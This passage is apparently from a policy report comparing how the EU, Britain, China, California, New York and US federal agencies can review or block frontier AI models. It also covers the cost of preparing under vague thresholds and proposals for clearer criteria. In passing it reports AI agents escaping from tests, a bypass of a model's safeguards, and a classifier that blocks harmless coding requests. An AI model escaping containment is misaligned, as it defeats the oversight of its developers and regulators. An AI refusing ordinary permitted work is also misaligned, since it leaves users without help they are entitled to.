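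A developer facing an interim measure gets these rights later, because it has access to the file only after the preliminary findings. It still has some protection before then, because *Article 94* of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives model developers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation. Under that regulation, authorities must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply. In an emergency, they can act first and hear the developer afterwards.

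A developer can also go to court. The Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. But suing doesn't automatically suspend a decision. Unless the judges suspended it early, a developer could win its case long after newer models had made the blocked one obsolete.

### What Brussels has done so far

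The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in August 2026. Mätzler, who represents model developers in the EU, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests asked about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

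On 11 September, after further reports about OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases", but he did not define an extreme case. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to publicly mention a recall in connection with specific incidents. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was also building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely only on developers' statements.

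The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about agents that had escaped from tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) dates the questions to the Friday before 9 November, while Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission contacted both companies in October. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO that the companies had reported incidents but that her officials lacked an overall picture. The officials had learned of some cases from the press. She wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe.

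According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, by early December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not publicly restricted a model or announced a fine under these powers.

These cases may be hard to win. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, because the Act exempts some research and the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Officials could then intervene well before release if that argument succeeds. Otherwise, a developer could run dangerous tests with little to fear from the Act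 until its model approached the market.

### Testing by agreement in Britain

UK AISI has some of the best public evidence about frontier models but no legal power to act on it. Developers choose which version of a model to provide, when to provide it and how much technical help to give. When the government set up the institute in November 2023, it said the institute would not be a regulator or take responsibility for release decisions.

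If a test produces an alarming result, the institute can tell the developer what to fix, warn ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre, and publish its findings. It tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, when Anthropic could still change them. But a developer that disagreed with the institute's findings could still release its model immediately.

The institute also has to consider that harsh public criticism might lead a company to offer it less access next time, although refusing a respected tester would make the company look bad. The arrangement has worked partly because developers want to find dangerous flaws themselves. It would be weakest when a company was in a hurry to release a model and expected testing to find problems.

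In the King's Speech of July 2024, the UK government said it would seek legislation to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. Its *Government response on cyber security for AI* later described the plan as binding requirements on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

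### China's filing before launch

China has the most direct control over public launches. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most general chatbots. The company assesses its own service and submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, with documents such as its data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions. Officials can test the service themselves before the national regulator completes the filing. The national regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

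A February 2024 technical document, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, sets out the pass marks for the tests. It lists 31 risks in five groups, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and infringement of other people's rights. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

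A developer can therefore rehearse much of the assessment. The 5% limit is also sensible, because without it a company could pass by building a chatbot that refuses almost everything. But officials still decide which answers are acceptable, and political instructions can change faster than a standard does.

A high score shows little about the abilities that worry Western governments. A model could answer every political question as officials wished and still write an exploit for a payment system. The measures also exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China, so a company that used a model only internally would not need to file it, and one that only published the weights might not either.

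The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, discusses loss of human control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It also sets out principles for grading risks by where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely people use it. But the framework is guidance, and it doesn't set a test score or level of ability at which officials would refuse a filing.

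The regulator can order a company to correct violations and, in serious cases, to suspend its service. The Interim Measures do not create a special appeal, but a company could use China's general procedures for administrative review and lawsuits. It would then be challenging an agency whose cooperation it needs for every later product.

### California and New York

SB 53 has applied in California since January 2026. It requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model before or when they deploy it. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and explain how far outside evaluators took part, but they don't have to commission an audit. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months.

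The report does not need state approval. Developers must tell the Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report, makes misleading statements or does not follow its own safety framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

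The rule on safety frameworks gives California a little indirect power over releases. If a company's framework says it will not release a model above a certain threshold, releasing one anyway breaks the law. But in the earlier example, a month's delay cost a developer $200 million, two hundred times the maximum penalty for one violation, so a company that considered only money would release the model. It could also avoid the violation by changing its framework first.

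New York nearly went further by giving courts the power to stop a release. The RAISE Act as first passed would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", though "unreasonable" was vague. The attorney general could have asked a court to enforce the ban and to impose penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

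The amended text drops that ban. It follows California in requiring published frameworks and reports, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalties fall to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Written criteria and the power to block

California and New York have set legal thresholds in deaths and dollars but cannot block a model for exceeding them. The federal government, by contrast, shut down Fable 5 within hours under a letter that stated no threshold. Legislators may be more willing to write precise rules when those rules have few consequences, while officials who expect to act in an emergency want room for judgement.

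The other systems don't fit this pattern well. Britain has neither a published threshold for intervention nor a power to intervene. China combines numerical pass marks with firm control over launches, which shows that a government can write down a test and enforce it. But China's test covers chatbot content, which officials can mark by reading the answers. A model's ability to shut down a payment network is harder to assess.

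The EU has a strong recall power and detailed written rules, but the rules mostly cover how developers assess and report risk. The test for a recall, "necessary and appropriate", is as vague as "advanced cyber capabilities" in the US order. A company could follow every instruction for its Model Report and still not know when the Commission would consider a recall justified.

The EU's procedure makes up for some of this. The Commission has to give reasons, and a court can examine them, so the first restricted developer would learn what officials considered too dangerous. Later developers could learn from the case if the Commission published enough of its reasoning. Other companies learned much less from the June letter to Anthropic. But a standard that develops through individual cases becomes clear only after officials have applied it several times, and the Commission has not yet used its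 power.

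## How unclear criteria delay preparation

Unclear criteria may delay preparation because preparing takes time and costs money, and the people who pay for it want to know whether they will need it. If the criterion is vague or secret, they can't find out, so they put off the spending until the government acts, and by then they have lost the time they needed. A standard that becomes clear one case at a time comes too late for organisations that have to prepare for the first case.

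The conclusion doesn't always follow, because someone who fears an expensive surprise may prepare even when there is no need.

### Waiting or overspending

Suppose an AI developer must spend $10 million on extra staff and an isolated copy of its next model to be ready for a government review. The criterion is so vague that the developer can only guess whether officials will designate the model, and it puts the chance at 30%. If they do and the developer isn't ready, the launch will be delayed and the developer will lose $25 million.

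With a 30% chance that its model qualifies and a $25 million loss if it is unprepared, the developer expects waiting to cost 0.3 × 25 = $7.5 million. That is less than the $10 million cost of preparing, so it waits. Under a clear rule, it would know whether its model qualified and would prepare only if it did, at an average cost of 0.3 × 10 = $3 million. If the loss from being unprepared were $40 million, waiting would cost 0.3 × 40 = $12 million on average, so the developer would prepare even under the unclear rule.

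| | Loss of $25 million if unprepared | Loss of $40 million if unprepared |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of waiting | $7.5 million | $12 million |
| Cost of preparing | $10 million | $10 million |
| Choice under the vague criterion | Wait | Always prepare |
| Expected cost of that choice | $7.5 million | $10 million |
| Average cost under a clear rule | $3 million | $3 million |

When criteria are vague, the developer delays preparing if the loss is below about $33 million ($10 million / 0.3). Above that amount, the developer prepares, but the work may be wasted.

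A criterion can help even if it leaves some doubt. Suppose a short public description of the threshold leads half of such developers to raise their estimate to 50% and the other half to lower theirs to 10%. With a loss of $25 million, the first half now prepare at a cost of $10 million, because waiting would cost them an expected $12.5 million. The rest wait and expect to lose $2.5 million. The average expected cost falls from $7.5 million to $6.25 million. But if the description moved the estimates only to 35% and 25%, everyone would still wait and the average would stay at $7.5 million.

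Clearer criteria can also reduce preparation. If the loss is $40 million, every developer prepares under the vague criterion, but only 30% would prepare under a clear one. The reduction is a pure saving if the other 70% had no need to prepare. A government might still prefer a vague criterion if it thought developers underestimated the harm their models could do to other people.

A clear criterion also achieves less when much of the harm would fall on people other than those deciding whether to prepare. A water utility might lose $25 million in a cyberattack while its customers lose another $50 million. If the chance of an attack is 30%, preparing would cost the utility $10 million and prevent an average of $22.5 million in losses, but only $7.5 million of that would be the utility's own, so it waits. Better information would change its decision only by raising its estimate of the chance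 of an attack above 40%. Otherwise, someone else has to pay for the preparation or require it.

### Nine months of work and one month of notice

Suppose a utility needs nine months to replace old equipment and gets one month's notice that a model able to attack it is about to go on sale. It is then exposed for eight months, during which models keep improving. In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a frontier model could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continued, the growth over eight months would be

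2^(8/4.7) ≈ 3.3

A utility that had prepared for a model capable of ten-hour attacks would face models capable of 33-hour attacks on the day it finished.

The calculation assumes that the utility does nothing before the notice and gains no protection until the work is finished. It also assumes that attackers get each new model immediately, which is probably too pessimistic. Attackers who had to rely on open models, which trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, would have abilities only 1.2 to 1.8 times those of the model in the warning. The assumed growth rate is probably too low, though, because later models, including Mythos Preview, exceeded the February estimate. With a doubling time of four months, the factor would be 4. None of these figures measures danger directly, since a model that can carry out an attack three times as long isn't necessarily three times as harmful.

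A published threshold would let the utility make its own forecast. If officials announced that they would act on any model able to complete an eight-hour attack, and the best current model could manage two hours, models would reach the threshold after two doublings, or 9.4 months. A utility that needed nine months to prepare would have to start almost immediately. It can't make this calculation from the phrase "advanced cyber capabilities".

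The Frontier Model Forum has testified that the cyber skills of recent models follow a long-standing trend. On that view, a careful utility could have seen the danger coming without an official threshold. In June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) also warned that they expected advanced hacking abilities to become broadly available within the year. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, quoted their statement: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The warning was a good reason to start work, but it was too general to help a utility with money for only one project this year decide which system to fix.

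### Rules, standards and secret rules

In his 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when officials work out what the law requires. They do so in advance when they write a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, and after someone has acted when they apply a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed. A rule takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work to use, because everyone has to predict how officials will apply it, often with expert advice, and officials then have to judge each case.

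Rules are therefore worth writing when many people face the same question. Suppose a precise threshold costs the government $100 million to develop and saves $4.5 million for each organisation that would otherwise have waited, the difference between $7.5 million and $3 million in the example. The threshold pays for itself if it helps at least 23 organisations. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so their savings alone might not justify the cost. But thousands of hospitals, banks and utilities also have to judge when dangerous models will arrive, and the threshold would be well worth writing if it also helped them make that judgement.

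However, rules become outdated, and this matters more for AI than for traffic. New models soon became too capable for the cyber range that UK AISI had spent five months building. If officials had to rewrite the threshold twice a year, they would have to repeat much of the work each time. A vague standard can last for decades because each new decision updates it.

Kaplow's comparison assumes that people can read the rule. The threshold that American officials set by August 2026 may be as exact as a speed limit for the NSA staff who apply it, but most outsiders can't read it or study past decisions, so they learn less from it than they would from an ordinary standard. Most of the organisations that could have used the rule still have to guess where the threshold is, even though the government has done the work of writing it.

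### Developers

Vagueness delays preparation only if preparation would have happened sooner had officials published their criteria. The evidence from developers on this point is mixed.

Two months after President Trump signed the order, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described "weeks of uncertainty" about how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether the process was really voluntary. A developer planning an August launch could not tell whether to allow a month for government review.

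Anthropic had no notice before the 18-day controls on Fable 5 in June. A published standard for jailbreaks might have shortened the negotiations, since Anthropic would have known what its new classifier had to achieve. It would not have prevented the controls, because Amazon's researchers found the bypass only after the launch. The limit on GPT-5.6 kept the models from the public for 13 days, and OpenAI learned of it too late to plan around it. If officials had published their criteria in May, OpenAI could have offered the models to its partners two weeks earlier and kept its original release date.

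These delays were short, and both companies continued to release frontier models after August, when the framework was complete but secret. There is no clear public case of a developer postponing a launch because it didn't know where the threshold was. Large developers could also find out by other means, because they had commented on a draft and could ask officials about a particular model.

They also had reasons to prepare without a government criterion. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra before it knew how dangerous the model was, behaving like the firm in the example that would lose a great deal if caught unprepared. Such caution can be wasteful, as when Fable 5's new classifier blocks harmless coding requests, but with Astra it turned out to be justified.

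Some preparation is useful wherever the threshold lies. The Congressional Research Service expected companies in the review to face probing questions about a model's design, its training data and attempts to defeat its safeguards. A company can organise that information before it knows whether its model qualifies for review.

Smaller companies had less information because officials generally left them out of the discussions, according to Semafor. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the campaign by more than 25 organisations to have the framework published, Stan reported. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that officials may have good reasons to withhold some parts, but objects to hiding the standards, requirements and operational details, partly because this puts smaller and open-source laboratories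 at a disadvantage.

This argument is weaker for open-source developers, because the reported exemption for open models would leave a company that publishes all its weights with nothing to prepare. But the company has to rely on conflicting press reports. Dahlkamp and colleagues described an exemption for "lower-cost" open models, so a company couldn't tell whether a large, expensive one would qualify. It also couldn't tell what would happen if it kept its best version closed for a few months before publishing the weights.

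Small developers of closed models probably have the strongest complaint. The exemption doesn't cover them, and most have no regular contact with the officials who could explain the threshold. The number with a model good enough to qualify is unclear and may be very small.

### Agencies

The June order gave agencies many tasks to complete in 30 or 60 days without settling who would do them. The Congressional Research Service found that roles were unclear for technical work, such as developing the benchmark. It listed six bodies for the voluntary framework alone, including the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and NIST. An agency that doesn't know whether it will run the tests or only comment on them has little reason to hire testers. This delay comes from an unclear division of labour, so publishing the level at which a model becomes dangerous would not resolve it.

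Money was a separate problem. The order relied on existing budgets, and the Treasury had made no specific request for 2027 to fund the clearinghouse for software flaws that it was supposed to lead. Departments normally prepare their requests many months ahead, so even a clear order would have come too late for the Treasury to include the clearinghouse in its 2027 request.

CISA was short of staff long before the order. In November 2025 its acting director wrote in an internal memo that the agency was "hampered by an approximately 40% vacancy rate across key mission areas", according to the Daily Herald. Some employees had lost their jobs in deliberate cuts and others had left. The order added to CISA's work, including tools and services for states, local authorities and critical infrastructure, and gave the government until 1 August to expand its routes for hiring cybersecurity specialists.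 A precise threshold would have helped the remaining staff set priorities, but it could not have filled the vacancies.

The clearinghouse is evidence that agencies can prepare without a threshold. The White House (2026) launched it in July as GOLD EAGLE to stop different organisations from scanning the same software and to send defenders a ranked list of what to fix. CyberScoop's *AI clearinghouse* page carried the White House's account that it was already receiving intelligence on flaws and setting priorities for patches, but that account gives no figures for how many flaws have been fixed. Still, officials started the clearinghouse before the deadline for defining a covered frontier model, probably because a software flaw needs repair whichever model finds it.

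Delays with different causes can add up in one organisation. Suppose an agency takes 12 months to set up a testing team. It spends two months waiting to learn what it must test, four getting the money and six hiring and training people. A clear criterion would remove the first two months. It might also shorten the wait for money, because a budget office is more likely to approve a request for "enough staff to test five models a year for these abilities" than one for "AI readiness". An unclear task can therefore cause some delays that look financial, but a clear criterion would not shorten the six months of hiring and training.

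### Hospitals, banks and utilities

A developer wants to know whether officials will designate its model, but an operator of critical infrastructure, such as a hospital, wants to know when criminals will be able to use such a model against it and which of its systems they could break into. A designation is useful to the hospital mainly as a warning.

Early access is meant to turn that warning into repairs. In April, Holley, who had tested Mythos for security flaws, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he was optimistic because the capabilities were reaching "the hands of defenders first". But after a partner uses the model to find a flaw, the software's maker has to write and test a patch, and each operator has to install it. A hospital may need to check that the patch doesn't disrupt medical equipment, and a power company may have to wait for a planned shutdown.

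The time available to prepare has varied greatly. The first partners got Mythos Preview 63 days before Fable 5 went on sale, but GPT-5.6's partners had only 13 days. Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report found that organisations fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws it studied in firewalls and similar devices within a year, and that the fixes took a median of 32 days. Thirteen days would have been too short for most of those repairs, even if someone had found every flaw on the first day and patches had already existed.

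A clearer threshold would do little for an operator that can't install patches quickly, and the operator shouldn't need one to start preparing. Much of the work that protects a hospital from AI-assisted attacks, such as replacing unsupported software and separating important machines from the office network, also protects it from ordinary criminals. If $6 million of the $10 million in the earlier example went on work that would repay its cost anyway, preparing for AI would add only $4 million. That is less than the $7.5 million expected loss from waiting, so the hospital should prepare even under a vague criterion.

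Many operators had not done this work before 2026, which suggests that something else was holding them back. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September that AI had not created a new set of security problems but had "dragged to the surface" existing ones, according to CyberScoop. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that AI will help defenders only if governments and companies put it to use quickly. Small utilities are usually held back by a lack of money and skilled staff.

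### The encryption warning of December 2026

In early December the government warned about a danger without describing it, and infrastructure operators had to decide what to do. The danger concerned public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never shared a secret set up a private connection. This cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve, such as finding which two large prime numbers were multiplied to produce a given number. A powerful quantum computer could solve some of these problems, so NIST has published post-quantum standards that use different mathematics.

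Two sets of discoveries became public within days of each other. In one, published on 30 November, Anthropic described a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reported that experts thought the attack fell far short of breaking either standard as used today. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quoted Anthropic as being "somewhat less confident in the math behind the two standards over the long run".

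On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office announced that American companies had disclosed other discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not tell whether the agencies meant the Anthropic research, and Otto's report linked the discoveries to it. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were unrelated to the 30 November papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

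The agencies assessed that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. Reuters reported that members of the administration's AI task force and companies that had signed the White House accord repeated this when they met that Thursday. The agencies did not define "immediate" or "widespread". Read literally, the statement rules out only a threat that is both. It would still be true if a foreign intelligence service could already break one unusual system, or if a method would work against most websites in three years.

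The agencies also called this their "current" assessment and did not name the affected systems. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* noted that the statement gave no timelines or technical requirements either. On the same day, the NSA described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems" in a separate release. Both descriptions can be true, because a serious threat may still be years away, but readers had to infer that.

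Whether a threat is immediate is also the wrong question for many organisations that have to replace their encryption. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a better one. If *x* is the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the years needed to replace the encryption and *z* the years until someone can break it, an organisation is already late when

*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a hospital must keep its records private for ten years and needs five to replace its encryption. It should start now unless it is confident that the current encryption will last at least 15 years, because attackers can copy encrypted records today and read them later. The NSA said that adversaries were already collecting data for this purpose. The hospital needs an estimate of how long the encryption will last (*z*), but it can conclude from "not immediate" only that *z* is probably more than zero.

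Operators could get some idea of the urgency from the deadlines that better-informed organisations set.

| Organisation | Deadline for moving to post-quantum encryption |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027, with critical systems earlier |
| Buyers of new equipment for US national security systems | From 1 January 2027 |
| Google | 2029 |
| US federal agencies, for their most important systems | 2030 or 2031, depending on the use |
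| Large organisations in Britain | A plan by 2028 and completion by 2035 |

The two companies that made the discoveries have set the earliest deadline for replacing encryption they already use, and they brought it forward from several years away. They are AI developers with unusually valuable secrets and skilled engineers, so a small bank may not face the same danger or be able to move as fast. The British date comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Press reports differ even on the final American deadline. Matishak and Martin wrote that Trump's June order on encryption gives agencies until 2035 to finish, while Otto wrote that it moved the deadline from 2035 to 2030. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), mentions 2030 and 2031 for high-value assets.

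A few companies knew more than everyone else. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was one of eight large technology companies that publicly backed the government's call to upgrade encryption systems. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," but said he couldn't share all the details, according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Customers of the eight companies had to decide how worried to be without the briefing.

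The result was alarm as well as uncertainty. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described experts struggling to judge how severe the threat was while Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged in price. A US official said that people did not have to hoard food.

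Secrecy made sense because naming the weak system would have told attackers where to look. The vague warning probably caused less delay than a vague threshold for AI models might, because the agencies were clear about the remedy. The NSA told operators of national security systems to list where they use public-key encryption, buy equipment that supports the new standards and plan to replace hardware that can't support them. Matishak and Martin reported that its guidance also suggested 3,072-bit RSA, a version of a common method with a longer key, as a possible stopgap. Operators could begin all of this without knowing which cipher was weak.

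Operators lacked a way to judge how fast to move. Richard Horne, head of Britain's NCSC, advised organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up but recommended "a measured approach" for most users. A regional water company might reasonably think it belonged in either group. It might also lack the resources to move quickly. Chris Hickman, of the security company Keyfactor, told Otto that the change would be hardest for critical infrastructure and others without enough money or staff. Keyfactor sells products for managing encryption, so Hickman has an interest in urging others to act, but his point about resources is hard to dispute.

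### The Ebola emergency of 2014

The World Health Organization has had a similar problem with disease outbreaks. Its director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern", which the International Health Regulations define as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The definition is public, but it doesn't specify a number of cases, deaths or affected countries.

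Guinea's Ebola outbreak became public in March 2014. In June, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warned that the epidemic was out of control. WHO declared an emergency on 8 August, after nearly 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

In 2015, a WHO-commissioned panel led by Barbara Stocking concluded that the delay was unjustifiable. It found weaknesses in WHO's leadership, culture and capacity for emergencies, and noted that countries had reasons to fear a declaration because others might restrict trade and travel. The panel did find one important fault in the criteria, which was that the regulations allowed only a full emergency or none. It recommended an intermediate level of alarm so that WHO could act earlier. A second committee reviewed the regulations themselves and reported in 2016 that the main failure was that countries and WHO had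 not carried them out. It also supported an intermediate level.

The Associated Press obtained internal WHO emails that suggested a political reason for the delay. In June 2014, officials discussing a declaration worried that it could anger the affected countries and damage their economies. They had enough information to see that the outbreak was serious, so a better definition would have added little to what they knew.

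A numerical threshold might still have helped by making the decision harder to postpone. WHO had counted about 600 cases in three countries by late June. If the regulations had required a declaration at 500 cases of Ebola in more than one country, the director-general would have had to make it about six weeks earlier, whatever the affected governments thought. Hospitals and donors could also have watched the count rise towards 500 and started preparing before the announcement. The same threshold would not work for a disease like seasonal flu, for which 500 cases are unremarkable.

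## Ways to write clearer criteria

A threshold of 500 Ebola cases would be easy to apply because health workers can count cases. People who want clearer criteria for AI have had to look for other designs because there is no similar count for a model's ability to attack a payment network.

### A public screen with secret tests

De Mooy would divide the criterion into two parts. Officials would publish a screen, based on computing power or capability, for deciding which models to review, but keep the tests themselves classified. Export controls on encryption have long worked this way. She wants developers to be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether the government will review it.

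If the June 2026 screen had covered any model that roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the public test of writing exploits, OpenAI would have known that GPT-5.6 Sol probably qualified and could have planned for a review. It still would not have known whether officials would limit the release. De Mooy addresses this with a closed list of outcomes: officials could let a release proceed, attach conditions, limit deployment, order a fixed delay while they gather evidence, or restrict the model under a named legal power. Each time, they would have to give written reasons based on published standards and explain how the developer could end a restriction.

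The public screen should be well below the secret threshold. If the NSA designated models that scored above 60 on its secret test, a public screen set at the equivalent of 40 would cause some unnecessary reviews. But a developer whose model scored the equivalent of 30 on the screen would know it had nothing to prepare, and a small mismatch between the two tests would be unlikely to let a dangerous model through.

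Someone also has to check the secret tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. They have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. But these centres already work closely with the agencies they would be checking, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of developers such as OpenAI. Their assessment would also take up part of a 30-day review.

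Under the same proposal, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. For example, a criterion might admit any company that runs a regional electricity network. Officials could not use that criterion to give early access to a political party's national committee.

### A common hazard scale

The US Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities by whether an accident could cause serious harm beyond the site, across it, or only close by. Biological laboratories use four biosafety levels, and people at the highest level work in sealed suits or through sealed cabinets. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would create a similar scale for AI, with required safeguards for each level.

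NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale together and publish it within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test its levels against real incidents.

A scale like this would have made the June dispute over Anthropic's models more specific. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so both would have had the same hazard level. After Amazon's researchers found the bypass, officials and Anthropic could have tested whether Fable 5's safeguards still met the standard for that level. The scale would also have given officials and OpenAI a shared rating for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI judged by its own scale.

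The comparison with nuclear material has limits. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and the amount in a building stays the same until someone moves it, but a model can become more dangerous when a user gives it better instructions, more computing time or new tools. Anthropic modelled its early safety levels loosely on biosafety levels, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records, but it had to decide for itself which abilities belonged at each level.

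Six months is also a tight deadline, given that UK AISI spent five months building one difficult cyber range. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of research and regulation to become safe. The first version of a scale would probably contain mistakes. Involving so many agencies could also repeat the confusion over roles that followed the June order, and the agencies might disagree about what to include. The November proposal does not list automated AI research, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) covers along with cyber and biological risks.

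The proposal would place federal examiners inside the companies, with full access to their facilities and models, to check that developers follow the scale. OpenAI's voluntary programme, announced the same month, is much narrower. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four outside organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluators and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

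The proposal is weaker on penalties. It would make companies liable for knowingly hiding serious risks or recklessly ignoring warning signs, but this rule appears in a section on military and intelligence AI. The proposal does not specify what would happen to a company that released a chatbot to the public without the safeguards required for the chatbot's level.

### A legal review with a deadline

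Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. Under the bill, MeriTalk reports, the Commerce Department would write regulations in coordination with the NSA and others. Developers would give the NSA each covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, before its first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. Reviewers would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

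The Act is clearest about time. It allows 30 days for a review, with a possible extension of 30 more. For Anthropic to release Fable 5 on 9 June, the NSA would have needed the model by 10 May, or by 10 April if it used the extension. The NSA might still have missed the bypass, since testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. The new classifier that ended the dispute might then have counted as a substantial modification. If so, a second 30-day review would have kept Fable 5 off the market for longer than the 19 days it was actually unavailable.

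A deadline also works only if reviewers can keep up. Suppose the NSA has three teams that can each review one model a month. If developers submit ten models at once, the teams can finish six within the 60 days, and the other four can go on sale without a completed review. A developer with something to hide would have a reason to submit when the queue was long. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, which makes the size of the government's own staff matter more.

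De Mooy also wants models to be released when the time runs out, but she would let officials continue a restriction if they used a defined legal power and gave their reasons. In the example, they could then hold back the one or two unreviewed models that worried them most.

Anthropic has drafted a bill with a different safeguard against arbitrary decisions. According to Dagens PS's *Kravet från Anthropic*, which draws on Politico's reporting, the government could stop a release only if the model created an acute risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from biological weapons, serious cyberattacks or a complete loss of control. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours to report an acute danger, and the department would then have to ask a federal court to stop the release. Developers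 could pay the evaluators only if the fee did not depend on the result.

Under this draft, the Commerce Department could not have cut off Fable 5 by letter, because the draft bars agencies from blocking a model on their own. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, so the court stage does not have to be slow. But officials would have had to show that a bypass discovered days earlier created an acute risk of catastrophe, which would have been very hard. Anthropic also has an interest in a high bar for intervention.

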